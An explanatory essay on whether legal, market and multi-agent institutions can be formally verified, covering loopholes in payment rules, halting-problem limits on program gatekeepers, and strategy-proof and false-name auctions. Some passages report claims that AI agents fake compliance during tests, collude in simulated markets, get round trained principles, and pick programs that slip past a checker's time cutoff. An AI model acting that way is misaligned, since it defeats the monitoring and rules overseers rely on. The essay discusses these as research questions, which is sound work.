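# Can legal, market and inter-agent systems be proved safe? Formal verification and loopholes in institutions

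## What would it mean to prove an institution safe?

Formal verification means proving mathematically, usually with a computer checking the proof, that a model of a system has a stated property. Engineers have used it for decades on computer chips, device drivers and communication protocols. Institutions are larger and less precisely defined. An institution consists of a set of rules, the means of enforcing them and the agents who act under them. Examples include tax systems, stock exchanges and online platforms where AI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps with little supervision) buy and sell for their owners. Some plans for a world with capable AI agents rely on law, markets and checks between agents for safety. Those plans would be better justified if someone could prove that these institutions are safe.

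The main obstacle to proving an institution safe is the loophole, a course of action that satisfies the wording of a rule but defeats its purpose. A clerk who pays out money without the required signature commits a breach, and an auditor can point to the missing signature. A customer who arranges her affairs so that she never needs a signature is using a loophole. She has not broken the rule, so enforcing it more strictly will not stop her.

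### Model, specification and derivation

A formal proof about a system has three parts. The model is a mathematical description of the system and its surroundings (not a trained AI model). The specification is an exact statement of the property to be proved. The derivation is the reasoning or computation that shows that the model satisfies the specification. Proposals for "guaranteed safe AI", which seek mathematical guarantees for AI systems, have the same structure. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2017) describes a verifier that takes descriptions of the system and its environment, along with a property, and returns yes or no. With a no, it usually also returns a counterexample, which is a run of the system in which the property fails. A yes applies to the world only so far as the world behaves like the model, and it concerns the property as written,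 which may not be the one people cared about.

Seshia and colleagues were writing about driverless cars and similar systems, but their remarks on environments also apply to institutions, where the people and AI systems acting under the rules are a large part of the environment. A device driver has a clear boundary with its environment, and verifiers usually let the modelled environment do everything the real one could do and somewhat more, so that the proof errs on the side of caution. When the environment includes people, it may be impossible even to list the variables that matter, and a model that lets the environment do almost anything produces so many spurious failures that verification is no longer useful.

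Model checking derives the answer by search. A program starts from the model's initial state, follows every permitted step to every reachable state, and tests the property along the way. Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis (2009), in *Model Checking*, trace the method to the early 1980s, when proofs by hand had turned out to be too hard to construct for large programs. The search runs automatically, and when the property fails, the program prints the steps that led to the failure. Some engineers use model checking for this feature alone. The method's weakness is handling large systems, because n components with m states each can have mⁿ states in combination, which Clarke and colleagues call the state explosion problem. Listing states one by one may be adequate for about a million states. Larger systems need compressed representations of the states or a simpler model.

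In theorem proving, someone writes down axioms about the system and rules of inference, then uses them to prove that every run has the property. Such a proof can cover infinitely many states because it reasons about them in general terms instead of checking each one. The main tool is the invariant, a condition that holds at the start and that every permitted step preserves, so it holds in every state the system can reach. Writing these proofs takes a lot of work, and Clarke and colleagues recall that in the early, manual form of the method, even a short program might require a long proof. Software now checks the steps and fills in many of them.

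### A payment rule and its proof

Suppose a bank's payment system must get a manager's approval for any transfer above 10,000 dollars. A common language for such rules is temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. G stands for "always" and F for "at some time". The rule becomes:

G ∀t ( executed(t) ∧ amount(t) > 10,000 → approved(t) )

This means that, at every moment, a manager has approved every transfer of more than 10,000 that the system has executed by then.

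The model allows three kinds of step. Customers may request any transfers they like, of any amount and in any order. A manager may approve a requested transfer at any time. The software may execute a requested transfer only if the amount is at most 10,000 or an approval is on record.

Here the formula's inner condition can itself serve as the invariant. At the start the system has executed nothing, so the condition holds trivially. A request executes nothing, and an approval adds to the approved transfers without removing any. An execution has to pass the software's check, so the newly executed transfer is either small enough or approved. Since every permitted step preserves the condition, it holds in every reachable state, for any number of customers and transfers, and this proves that the software obeys the rule.

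A model checker gives the same result for a smaller version with three requested transfers. Each transfer is for either 4,000 or 12,000, is approved or not, and is executed or not, which makes 8 combinations per transfer and 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 in all. The search reaches 343 of them, and none contains an executed, unapproved transfer of 12,000. If a programmer deletes the check from the software, the search soon finds a counterexample in which the system pays out 12,000 with no approval on record. With ten transfers, the number of combinations passes a billion.

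The approval rule forbids something, which makes it what computer scientists call a safety property. The term is much narrower than the everyday word. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, gave exact definitions. A safety property holds when some "bad thing" never happens, and any violation occurs at an identifiable point in the run, after which nothing can put it right. A liveness property holds when some "good thing" eventually happens, and however a run has gone so far, some continuation would still satisfy it. "The system eventually executes every approved transfer" is a liveness property:

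G ∀t ( approved(t) → F executed(t) )

An invariant is enough to prove a safety property. Proving a liveness property requires a different argument, typically based on a quantity that keeps falling but cannot fall forever, such as the number of transfers ahead in the queue. Alpern and Schneider also proved that every property of a system's runs is the combination of a safety property and a liveness property.

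An institution needs both kinds of property. The software newsletter Computer Things points out that a system which does nothing satisfies every safety property, and a bank that refuses all transfers never breaks the approval rule. A deadline such as "the bank must pay within three days" is also a safety property by Alpern and Schneider's definition, although it sounds like a promise of something good, because there is a definite moment at which the bank has failed to keep it.

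### Three transfers of 4,000

Now a customer who wants to move 12,000 without involving a manager sends three transfers of 4,000. For each transfer, the condition amount(t) > 10,000 is false, so the formula holds and the system pays out 12,000 with no approval on record. The proof is still valid, and the software has no bug. But the specification covered only single transfers, and the bank was concerned about large sums leaving without a second person's review.

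A model checker would have found this route if someone had told it to check the property "no customer moves more than 10,000 a day in unapproved transfers". In the same cut-down model, with all three transfers coming from one customer on one day, that property fails, and the counterexample is the three transfers of 4,000. The checker could find the gap only after a person had thought of the property that exposes it.

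Specialists also find it natural to write rules that are triggered by a single transaction. *Runtime Verification of Temporal Properties over Out-of-order Data Streams* (2017) contains four formulas for a bank's reporting duties. One requires a report within three time units of any transaction above 2,000 dollars, and the other three also start from a single transaction above that threshold. A customer who never exceeds 2,000 dollars in one transaction triggers none of them. The paper uses the formulas to test a monitor, a program that checks a system's events against a rule while the system runs, and does not propose them as law.

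The repair is to add up transfers over a time window:

G ∀t ( executed(t) ∧ total(t) > 10,000 → approved(t) )

Here total(t) is the amount of t plus the amounts of all transfers the same sender made in the 24 hours before t. The customer's third transfer brings her total to 12,000, so it now requires approval. The software has to keep a record of recent transfers, and the proof requires a stronger invariant, namely that this record matches what the system has paid out. Neither is very difficult. *From Complex Event Processing to Simple Event Processing* (2017) describes an existing temporal logic with sums and averages built in. A fraud specification in *Differentially Private Runtime Monitoring* (2026) raises a flag when more than 10,000 goes to any single recipient within 30 days.

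The customer can still send 4,000 a day for three days. A longer window would slow her down but require more approvals for everybody else. Deciding who counts as one sender is harder. If she owns three companies and each sends 4,000, each sender's total stays at 4,000. The formula compares sender labels in a database, and the model includes neither who controls each sender nor the step of opening a company.

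American law on cash reporting has faced the same question. Banks must report cash transactions above 10,000 dollars, though they don't need approval for them. Under *§ 1010.313 Aggregation* in the eCFR, the US government's online code of regulations, several cash transactions count as one if the bank knows that they are "by or on behalf of any person" and total more than 10,000 dollars in or out in one business day. This is the repaired rule, with a calendar window. Banks then asked how to treat companies with a common owner. *Currency Transaction Report Aggregation for Businesses with Common Ownership* (2012), from the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, presumes that separately incorporated businesses are independent persons. A bank may conclude otherwise if, for instance, the businesses share staff and an address, or one company's account repeatedly pays another's expenses.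 In the guidance's example, two such companies deposit 6,000 and 5,000 dollars on the same day, and the bank should report 11,000. The guidance adds that there are "no universal rules applicable to any situation."

How a rule applies can also depend on whose knowledge it refers to. In another FinCEN ruling, a customer gives 7,000 dollars to each of two agents of the same money transmitter on the same day. Neither agent knows about the other transaction, but the company knows about both. National Law Review's *FinCEN's Proposed CDD Rule* (2026) explains that banks must identify everyone who owns 25 per cent or more of a corporate customer, along with one person who has significant responsibility for running it. If five owners hold 20 per cent each, none of them meets the ownership threshold.

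Moving the main reporting threshold would still let people split transactions to stay under it. A September 2026 order requires some money services businesses near the Mexican border to report cash transactions of 1,000 dollars or more. According to National Law Review's *FinCEN Reissues Geographic Targeting Order for Money Services Businesses* (2026), FinCEN also encourages reports of transactions that appear to have been split to stay under 1,000 dollars.

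The eCFR's *§ 1010.314 Structured transactions* addresses this by forbidding certain conduct "for the purpose of evading" the reporting requirements, whatever the amounts. Lawyers distinguish rules, which fix in advance what is forbidden, from standards, which leave the judgement to a later decision-maker. The 10,000 threshold is a rule, while the ban on evasion works more like a standard, because someone has to decide afterwards what the customer intended. Because the ban depends on intent, it covers splits that nobody listed beforehand, but a verifier working from amounts and timestamps cannot check it.

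### Four claims behind one phrase

"Verified as safe" can mean at least four things, and the payment example separates them.

| Claim | In the payment example |
|---|---|
| The software follows the rule | The system never executes an unapproved transfer above 10,000 |
| The agents follow the rule | Managers do not lend out their passwords, and customers do not forge approvals |
| The rule serves its purpose | No large sum leaves without a manager's judgement, however the customer arranges it |
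| The whole produces safe outcomes | Approval stops theft and fraud, and honest customers still get their money moved |

The invariant proof established that the software follows the rule. It told the bank nothing about a manager who approves every request unread.

Whether AI agents follow rules is a separate research problem. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) surveys ways of designing AI systems to comply with law. It lists the level of assurance as one of the designer's choices, with "formal guarantees" or "probabilistic specifications" as the options. A formal guarantee would need a model of the agent itself, and Seshia and colleagues counted modelling systems that learn among the field's main unsolved difficulties. Even an agent guaranteed to obey the law could send three transfers of 4,000 under the original bank rule, since that rule permits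 it.

Purpose is harder to pin down because it does not come as a formula. If somebody writes it as one, that formula is another specification, and people can again ask whether it captures what they wanted. A proof can still help by showing that a detailed rule implies a broader one, as the windowed rule would if the bank's whole aim were a daily limit per account. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (2026) makes the related point that institutions can improve the performance of a group of AI agents without directing the group to desirable ends.

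*Where Reliability Lives* (Marsden, Collecutt and Marsden, 2026) reports an experiment in which a system enforced its rules and still produced poor outcomes. In a simulated settlement, a central ledger checks every attempted act against the state of the world and refuses invalid ones. The experimenters tampered with the inhabitants' minds in several ways, including replacing them all with a language model and feeding them false testimony. Five properties that the ledger enforces held in every run. For instance, the language model's agents made 2,581 claims to have completed a task, and the ledger accepted no false ones. But a single falsehood from a trusted source led to roughly nine hundred futile actions in each affected run. The ledger correctly refused all 5,455 of the resulting attempts, but this did not prevent the wasted effort. The experiment is not a proof, and this part of the study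 had only three runs per condition, but it is an adequate counterexample to the claim that things go well whenever the rules hold.

### Why AI agents make the question pressing

Several recent proposals rely heavily on institutions to keep AI safe. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes institution design among its topics, covering market mechanisms adapted to AI participants and systems of reputation, mediation and contract that would give self-interested agents reasons to cooperate. It proposes research and gives no evidence that such mechanisms work. Kolt and colleagues make a modest claim for law, which they call a "lower bound" that complements other methods.

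*Institutional AI* (2026) goes furthest, arguing that safety has to rest on public rules with monitoring and sanctions, because capable agents under pressure can get round the principles their developers trained into them and can fake compliance during tests. It cites experiments on collusion between language models in simulated markets, where firms choose how much to produce and total output determines the price. Such experiments give evidence of how particular AI models behave under particular sanctions, but they don't establish what a more capable agent would do.

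A sceptic can use the premise against the conclusion, because an agent capable enough to get round its own training might also get round a statute, a trading rule or an auditor. The customer with three transfers needed no special skill, and a population of AI agents could try variations far faster than a regulator issues guidance. Researchers can measure how often AI systems actually find such gaps. The defender's best reply is that institutional rules are public and their enforcement is observable, so people can find and repair a gap, whereas a fault inside an agent's reasoning may stay hidden. That reply holds only if people repair the gap before the damage is done and enforcement withstands an agent that is looking for a way past it. Marsden and colleagues say that their experiments did not test such an agent.

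## Can every breach of a fixed rule be ruled out in advance?

The proof that the bank's payment software obeys the approval rule covered a single program, which the bank had written itself. A platform for AI agents may have to accept programs that the agents write, such as trading strategies or payment schedules. Suppose it has a fixed, clear rule that no program may transfer more than 10,000 dollars without approval. The platform wants to read each program before running it, admit every program that will keep the rule and refuse every one that will break it. Computability theory, the branch of mathematics that studies what computers can work out in principle, shows that no procedure can do this for all programs. Some individual programs can still be proved safe, as the bank's was.

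### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

The halting problem is the task of telling, from the text of any program and its input, whether the program will finish or run forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this in every case. If a program D could, a programmer could use it to write another program, G. G would take the text of any program and use D to find out whether that program halts when given its own text as input. If D's output was "halts", G would run forever, and if it was "runs forever", G would halt. Given its own text, G would therefore do the opposite of what D's output said it would do. D would be wrong about G, so no program can be right in every case.

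We can confirm that a program halts by running it until it does, but no procedure can confirm, for every program that runs forever, that it will never stop. If such a procedure existed, we could run it alongside any program until either the program halted or the procedure confirmed that it never would. That would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

Rice's theorem (1953) extends the result to almost everything one might want to know about what programs do. As Gumbau Mezquita (2026) states it in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, no algorithm can decide, for all programs, any non-trivial property of the function a program computes. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others lack it. For example, no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether it ever outputs a number above 10,000. The theorem does not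 cover properties of a program's text, such as whether it has at most 100 lines, which is easy to check.

### A program that is safe if a puzzle has no solution

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) applies the argument to harm. It describes a program that first runs some other program in isolation and then calls a routine that harms people. The whole program does harm exactly when the other program halts, so a procedure that could recognise every harmful program would also solve the halting problem.

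*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) describes the same construction using a gatekeeper who must keep programs from opening a safe. The troublesome program is "solve this puzzle, then open the safe", where the puzzle is a search that stops only if it finds a solution. One example checks the even numbers from 4 upwards for one that is not the sum of two primes, and opens the safe if it finds one. According to Goldbach's conjecture, no such number exists. Mathematicians have found no exception below 4 × 10¹⁸, but nobody has proved the conjecture. The program is short and easy to read, but certifying it as safe would require proving the conjecture.

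A certificate is a finite piece of evidence that a computer can check in finite time, such as a formal proof. No rulebook can provide a certificate for every safe program and for no unsafe one. If one did, we could take any puzzle and write a program that searches for a solution and opens the safe only if it finds one. We could then run the search while also going through all possible certificates for the program. If the puzzle has a solution, the search would find it. If it has none, the program is safe, so we would eventually find its certificate. We could therefore always determine whether a puzzle has a solution, which would solve the halting problem, and that is impossible. The argument puts no limit on the length of the rulebook or the time spent looking for certificates, so faster computers would not help.

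### What finite evidence can confirm

Pérez-Acle applies this reasoning to three requirements: a program must never perform a forbidden act, its published output must not depend on a secret value (0 or 1), and it must eventually answer every request. For each requirement, the table gives programs for which a puzzle determines whether they comply.

| Requirement | Complies only if the puzzle has no solution | In breach only if the puzzle has no solution |
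|---|---|---|
| Never perform the forbidden act | Solve the puzzle, then perform the act | No such program is possible |
| Keep the secret | Solve the puzzle, then publish the secret | If the secret is 0, publish 0 at once; if it is 1, solve the puzzle first, then publish 0 |
| Answer every request | On request n, work on the puzzle for n steps, and answer unless that solves it | Solve the puzzle, then answer |

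A program in the middle column means that no list of compliant programs can be complete, and one in the right-hand column means the same for breaches. So for a prohibition, running a program will expose every breach, but no rulebook can certify every compliant program. For secrecy and eventual response, neither list can be complete. Some leaks are still easy to confirm, such as when a program publishes 3 under one secret and 5 under the other, because two short records prove the leak. The leak in the table can't be confirmed this way because one of its two reports stays empty, and an observer can't tell whether an entry will still appear.

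The common reason is that a certificate can establish only what a finite record of events settles. Such a record can show that a program has opened a safe, but not that it never will. Pérez-Acle proves that compliance with a rule about visible behaviour can be certified exactly when a finite record can settle it, and advises people who write rules to require a visible act where they can, such as publishing a signed statement before doing anything else. Once a program has published the statement, nothing it does later can undo its compliance. This makes compliance possible to confirm, but it also limits the protection the rule gives, because the program can then do anything without breaking it.

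A sound rulebook, meaning one that never certifies an unsafe program, fails to certify at least one safe program of about its own size. Pérez-Acle shows how to write such a program. It searches for a certificate of its own safety under the rulebook and, if it finds one, takes the forbidden action of opening the safe. If the rulebook certified this program, the program would open the safe, and the rulebook would not be sound. A sound rulebook therefore never certifies the program, so the program never opens the safe and is safe. If the rulebook's checker is n bits long, the program is n bits plus a constant. Someone who trusts the rulebook can see that the program is safe and add it by hand, but the enlarged rulebook then fails to certify another safe program built in the same way.

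If programs may run for at most T steps, a gatekeeper can check any of them by running it for T steps in a sandbox, an isolated environment where a forbidden act has no effect. Pérez-Acle proves that the worst-case time of any checker that is always right must grow roughly in proportion to T, assuming that computers can simulate one another efficiently. This is because a program can run the checker on its own code and then do the opposite of what it predicts, so any checker that finishes well within the limit is wrong about that program.

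This also answers the objection that real computers are finite. A program with 100 bits of memory, enough for about twelve letters of text, has 2¹⁰⁰ possible states. If a checker had to take that many steps, at a billion steps a second, it would need about 40 trillion years.

These proofs come from a preprint with one author, but they rest on textbook constructions, and the central ones are a few lines long.

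### Random programs and hostile ones

Pérez-Acle also measured how often the problem arises in programs not designed to cause it, using 2.2 million random programs for a simple simulated computer, 200,000 at each of eleven lengths from 4 to 24 instructions. Of these, 1.6 per cent were unsafe. A test that monitored each program for 8 steps caught every unsafe program of 4 instructions but missed 30.2 per cent of those with 24. At that length, monitoring for 16 steps cut the misses to 2.9 per cent, and 32 steps cut them to 0.2 per cent. With 64 steps the test missed two unsafe programs in the whole sample, and with 128 or more it missed none.

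For secrecy, by contrast, lengthening the test beyond 64 steps did not reduce the share of compliant programs it wrongly rejected, which stayed between 0.03 and 0.37 per cent, depending on program length. Pérez-Acle examined these rejected programs at two of the longer test lengths. Every one published the same endless sequence under both secrets but at different speeds, so one report was longer than the other at any cut-off.

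In a separate experiment, Pérez-Acle tested eight gatekeepers at eight time limits, each against a program written to run that gatekeeper and do the opposite of what it predicted. The gatekeeper that ran the program for the full time limit was always right, while the other seven were always wrong. Those seven included one that ran the program for half the limit and one that searched the code for the forbidden instruction.

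Random instruction sequences poorly represent the programs an institution would face, because agents submit programs for a purpose. An agent trying to get past the gate would choose the rare program that the test misses. The low error rates give some reassurance about accidents, but they do not show how well a short test would work against an agent that knows the cut-off.

### A claim from Kolmogorov complexity

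In another 2026 preprint, *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, Hasan uses a different argument to claim a limit on verification. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A million zeros have low complexity because a very short program prints them, whereas the results of a million coin tosses almost certainly have no description much shorter than the full list. Hasan encodes an AI system's input, its output and the applicable policy as one string x. The theorem is that any sound formal system has a threshold n such that it cannot prove, for any x, that x complies with the policy and has complexity greater than n.

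If the system could prove statements of the form "x has complexity at least n" for arbitrarily large n, a program could search the system's proofs for one of these statements and print its x. The program needs only a fixed amount of code plus the digits of n, so for large n its length is much less than n. Since it prints x, x has complexity below n, which contradicts the statement the system proved.

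Hasan's theorem concerns a joint claim, that a case is both compliant and highly complex, and only the complexity is hard to prove. The theorem therefore does not establish Hasan's conclusion that no fixed verifier can certify all compliant cases of high complexity. If a policy caps transfers at 10,000 dollars, a checker can approve a 4,000-dollar transfer by reading the amount, even if a memo of a million random digits makes the record very complex. Hasan sensibly recommends attaching a proof of compliance to each case, but a fixed system would still have to check those proofs, so the conclusion, if true, would apply to them too. Pérez-Acle's omitted program is better evidence of a limit, since there the rulebook cannot certify compliance itself.

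### What a gatekeeper can still do

The impossibility theorems show that no checker can judge every program correctly. CSER's *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), a reply from a Cambridge centre that studies extreme risks, pointed out that engineers want proofs about particular programs. Similarly, no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof. Alfonseca and colleagues had argued that restricting the class of programs would not work for a superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than any person, because such a system would need a general-purpose programming language and would take the state of the world as input. CSER replied that designers could build even a very capable system that does not run arbitrary programs as parts of itself.

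Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, also favour building systems from parts with proven properties. They require every system to stop after a limited number of steps, which makes its properties decidable, though the check may take impractically long. They note that putting a language model in a loop, as developers do to build an agent, removes the guarantee unless someone also limits the loop.

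Gumbau Mezquita objects that this answers the question only for one fixed system at one moment, and argues that no algorithm can tell in general whether a safety property will still hold after a system next changes its own code. In *On Controllability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2020) accepts that people can fully verify a tic-tac-toe program, but argues that safety work has to address the worst case, which he takes to be a superintelligence that keeps improving itself.

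An institution can treat each changed program as a new submission and refuse it until someone supplies a certificate, an option that the designer of a single all-purpose system may not have. This works only if the institution can stop agents from changing a program after admission, which is a problem of enforcement, not computability.

Pérez-Acle's admission theorem sets out what refusal makes possible. Let P be the set of programs that keep the rule, and O the programs within P that the gatekeeper is obliged to admit. The gatekeeper needs a set A of admitted programs such that

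O ⊆ A ⊆ P

A gatekeeper that always reaches a verdict can meet these terms exactly when some decidable set A fits between O and P. A must contain every program the gatekeeper must let in and none that it must keep out, but it may include or omit the remaining safe programs. If the gatekeeper may leave some programs waiting indefinitely, a procedure need only be able to eventually confirm each member of A. When O equals P, the theorem reduces to an earlier result by Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider in *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (2006), and the halting problem applies in full.

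For the payment platform, O would depend on how the access rules are worded. Suppose the platform must admit every standing order that pays a fixed sum of at most 10,000 dollars a month to a named account. Its software can recognise these orders from their form, so the platform can admit them all and still keep out every forbidden program. If the platform instead had to admit every program that is in fact harmless, and agents could write programs in a general-purpose language with no limit on running time, it could not avoid admitting some harmful ones too.

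The drawback is that the gatekeeper also rejects some safe programs. Pérez-Acle estimated how many by applying the crudest possible lists to complete collections of tiny systems with three, four and five states. For the prohibition, the list admitted only systems that contain no forbidden act anywhere. It rejected 28 per cent of the safe systems with three states and 53 per cent of those with five. The corresponding list for secrecy rejected 65 per cent and 89 per cent. Exact checking is possible in such small systems, so these rejections result from the crude lists and not from a mathematical limit. More careful methods, which gave a verdict only on firm evidence, did better. On 483,641 programs of up to four instructions, they settled 98.2 per cent of the safety cases without error. For secrecy, they settled 42.6 per cent of the programs whose true status was known. These results don't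 show how many safe programs a real platform would reject, but they suggest that the number depends heavily on the rule and on the effort put into the checker.

Engineers already accept checkers that reject some safe programs. The Linux operating system, for example, has a verifier that allows small extension programs into its core only if it can prove them safe. With proof-carrying code, whoever writes the program must supply the proof, so the receiving system only has to check it. Gumbau Mezquita argues that a supervisor able to audit a general AI system would itself be a general AI system in need of an auditor. A program that only checks supplied proofs avoids this regress, because it can be small and fixed however capable the proof's writer is.

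Another way around the problem is to block a prohibited act without judging the program that attempts it, as the bank's payment software did with unapproved transfers. This works for prohibitions on acts that the software controls. It cannot guarantee that an answer eventually comes, because blocking one act does not make another happen.

### From programs to courts and markets

Pérez-Acle gives three conditions for the impossibility theorems to apply. Agents must submit code in a language that can express any computation, with no fixed limit on running time. The rule must concern visible behaviour. And every verdict must rest on evidence that a machine can check. Trading platforms that run their customers' programs could meet all three, although most would fail the first by imposing a time limit.

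Courts are less like the gatekeeper in the theorems. They mostly judge past acts, and a finite record can be enough to establish whether someone broke a prohibition. A judge may also rely on testimony that no machine could check, and may punish, whereas the gatekeeper can only admit or refuse. A regulator that licenses products before sale is more like the gatekeeper, but it can refuse for lack of evidence. Market supervisors have less information than the gatekeeper, which can read every line of the program. They rarely see a trader's code, and human traders have none to read. Predicting how self-interested traders will respond to one another adds a further difficulty, which game theorists study separately.

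The theorems about submitted programs also concern breaches only, so they do not cover loopholes such as the three transfers of 4,000 dollars.

An older result is closer to the problem of loopholes because it concerns what can be reached through permitted steps alone. In *Protection in Operating Systems* (1976), Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman modelled the rules by which users of a computer system obtain and pass on rights, such as the right to read a file. They showed that no algorithm can determine, for every system of rules, whether a given user could ever acquire a given right. This holds even "under surprisingly weak assumptions", though the question is decidable in restricted cases. Law also lets people create companies, assign rights to them and delegate powers, so the same difficulty could arise there, but proving it would first require writing the relevant law as a model of this kind.

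Research has partly established how restricted the rules for AI agents that use software tools must be to allow analysis in advance. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) studies policies that a gate applies before each action, such as a daily cap on transfers to any one recipient, or a ban on sending anything after the user has withdrawn permission. It shows that an algorithm can analyse policies built from totals that only rise, such as the amount transferred in a day, using a manageable amount of memory. If a policy may use two counters that can also fall, like account balances, no algorithm can tell in every case even whether the policy is non-trivial (roughly, whether it permits some conduct and forbids some). The gate could still apply such a policy one action at a time, but the people who wrote it would have no general method for working out in advance what it permits.

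## What can be proved about markets and games among self-interested agents?

Economists usually prove results about markets by assuming that each agent pursues its own interest and working out what behavior the rules make worthwhile, without examining the traders' programs. A mechanism is a rule that turns agents' reports or bids into an outcome and payments. It is strategy-proof if no single agent can gain by misreporting what it wants. Some mechanisms have been proved strategy-proof, and the best-known proof takes only a few lines.

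### Honest bidding in a second-price auction

In a second-price auction for one item, everyone submits a sealed bid, and the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Economists also call it a Vickrey auction, after William Vickrey, who analysed it in 1961. Suppose the item is worth 10 to Ana, 8 to Ben and 3 to Cara, and all three bid those amounts. Ana wins and pays 8, for a gain of 2.

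To see why honest bidding is best, let v be what the item is worth to a bidder and m the highest bid among her rivals. If she wins, she pays m and gains v − m. If she loses, she gains 0. Her own bid determines which of these she gets, but it has no effect on m. An honest bid of v wins when m is below v and loses when m is above v, so her gain is always

max(v − m, 0)

Every other bid also yields either v − m or 0, so none can do better. If Ben bids 11 to win, he pays 10 for something worth 8 to him. If Ana bids 7 hoping for a bargain, she loses the item to Ben and gives up her gain of 2.

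The proof holds for any number of bidders and assumes nothing about how sensible they are, because rivals affect the bidder only through the number m. In a first-price auction, by contrast, the winner pays her own bid, so Ana would want to bid somewhat less than 10. How much less would depend on her guess about Ben.

### Machine-checked auctions

Kerber, Lange and Rowat (2018), in *An Introduction to Mechanized Reasoning*, use a formal proof of Vickrey's theorem to introduce economists to proof assistants, programs that check every step of a proof. Auctions of several items are harder, since a bidder may want a particular combination. The standard generalisation of Vickrey's auction is the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism. It allocates the items so that the winning bids add up to as much as possible, and it charges each winner for what her presence costs the others:

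price = (the most the others' bids could total without her) − (what the others' winning bids total with her)

*Proving soundness of combinatorial Vickrey auctions and generating verified executable code* (Caminati, Kerber and colleagues, 2013) works through an example with two items, A and B, and three bidders, here called Dan, Ella and Finn. Dan offers 2 for the pair and nothing for a single item. Ella and Finn each offer 2 for either item. The mechanism gives A to Ella and B to Finn. Ella pays nothing because the others' winning bids total 2 whether or not she takes part. The same is true of Finn.

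Caminati and colleagues defined this auction in the proof assistant Isabelle and proved that every valid set of bids leads to exactly one outcome, in which no item goes to two people and no payment is negative. Isabelle then generated a working program from the definition, which removes one source of error because nobody has to translate the design into software by hand. They chose a well-understood auction, whose result nobody had doubted, to demonstrate the method.

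Their proof did not deal with incentives. Barthe, Gaboardi and colleagues (2016), in *Computer-aided Verification in Mechanism Design*, gave the first machine-checked proof that honest bidding is best under VCG. They treated strategy-proofness as a comparison between two runs of a program that calculates a bidder's payoff. In one run she bids her true value and in the other she bids any amount, while the other bids stay the same. If the honest run never gives a lower payoff, the mechanism is strategy-proof. In the second-price example, Ben's honest run gives 0 and his run with a bid of 11 gives −2, and a proof has to cover every such pair. Tools designed for comparing runs, which had already worked well for proofs in cryptography, automated most of the steps, and the researchers proved a handful of difficult ones by hand.

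Their main case was a general method for turning any algorithm that chooses outcomes into a mechanism that rewards honesty. The guarantee is weaker than strategy-proofness because honest reporting gives an agent the best result only on average, and it assumes that the other agents are honest and that their preferences follow a known distribution. But a single proof covers every algorithm a designer might use with the method.

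Language models have since made this kind of work much cheaper. *EconCSLib* (Garg, 2026) describes a library for Lean, another proof assistant, in which language models write the formal proofs and Lean checks them. The library contains complete formalizations of 20 papers, 14 of them Garg's own, and a shared module on auctions that covers strategy-proofness and VCG. Formalizing one paper uses about a week's allowance on a $200-a-month subscription. Lean cannot check whether a formal statement matches the meaning of the original, and Garg reports that errors are most common in this translation. The workflow therefore puts each paper's definitions and theorem statements in a short file for people to review, separate from the proofs, which can exceed 100,000 lines.

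Even a carefully formalized paper may rely on results that nobody has formalized. *Computing Multi-Slot First-Price Pacing Equilibria at Scale via Entropic Smoothing* (2026), on auctions with several advertising slots, has Lean proofs for every theorem in its three main technical sections, but it cites earlier work for the claim that its optimisation method converges.

### When Ana and Ben agree beforehand

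According to Caminati and colleagues, leading auction theorists do not doubt the important theorems in their field. They worry more that the theory covers too little of what happens in complicated auctions.

Strategy-proofness, for example, only guarantees that no agent can gain by lying alone. Suppose Ana and Ben agree before the second-price auction that Ben will bid 0. Ana bids 10, wins, and pays Cara's bid of 3 instead of Ben's 8. She saves 5 and can give Ben 2 of it, so both gain at the seller's expense. The proof remains valid, because Ana's honest bid is still her best bid and Ben, facing a rival bid of 10, could not have gained by himself.

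The same incentives also help keep Ben to the deal. Once Ana has bid 10, he cannot profit from breaking his promise, because he would have to pay 10 for an item worth 8 to him. In a first-price auction, Ana would have to lower her bid to a little over 3 to benefit from the deal, and Ben could then win the item by bidding 4.

To rule out such deals, a designer would need to prove that no group can gain by misreporting together and sharing the proceeds. That claim is false for the second-price auction, and Ana and Ben's agreement is a counterexample.

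### One bidder under two names

The VCG theorem also assumes that each agent submits only one report. Suppose Finn does not exist and Ella has opened a second account in his name. Each item is worth 2 to her, and the pair is worth 4. If she bids honestly under her own name, she wins both items and pays 2, because Dan would otherwise have won the pair with his bid of 2. If she bids under both names, she wins both items and pays nothing. A verified program would calculate these prices correctly, because its input does not include who controls each name.

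Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara (2004), in *The effect of false-name bids in combinatorial auctions*, introduced false-name bidding as a new kind of fraud in internet auctions, where a bidder may need only another email address to bid under a second name. They proved that VCG is vulnerable to it, and that no combinatorial auction can both make false names unprofitable and always reach an efficient outcome, meaning one where nobody can be made better off without making somebody else worse off.

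*The Cost of Sybils, Credible Commitments, and False-Name Proof Mechanisms* (2023) reports that, under some mild assumptions, an auction of m different items that is proof against false names can guarantee at most 2/(m + 1) of the greatest achievable total value. For nine items, that is a fifth. For one item, the limit is 1, which implies no loss of value. This fits the single-item second-price auction, where an extra bid by the same person can only raise the price she pays.

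False names can also backfire, as *VCG Under False-name Attacks* (2019) points out. Suppose Dan wants only one item, either A or B, and offers 1 for it. Under her own name, Ella wins both items and pays 1. Under two names, she pays 1 for each, or 2 in total. *Combinatorial Auctions with Decreasing Marginal Utilities* shows that false names never help if the other bidders' combined valuation is submodular, which roughly means that an extra item adds less value the more items they already have. Dan's earlier bid, which was only for the complete pair, violated that condition.

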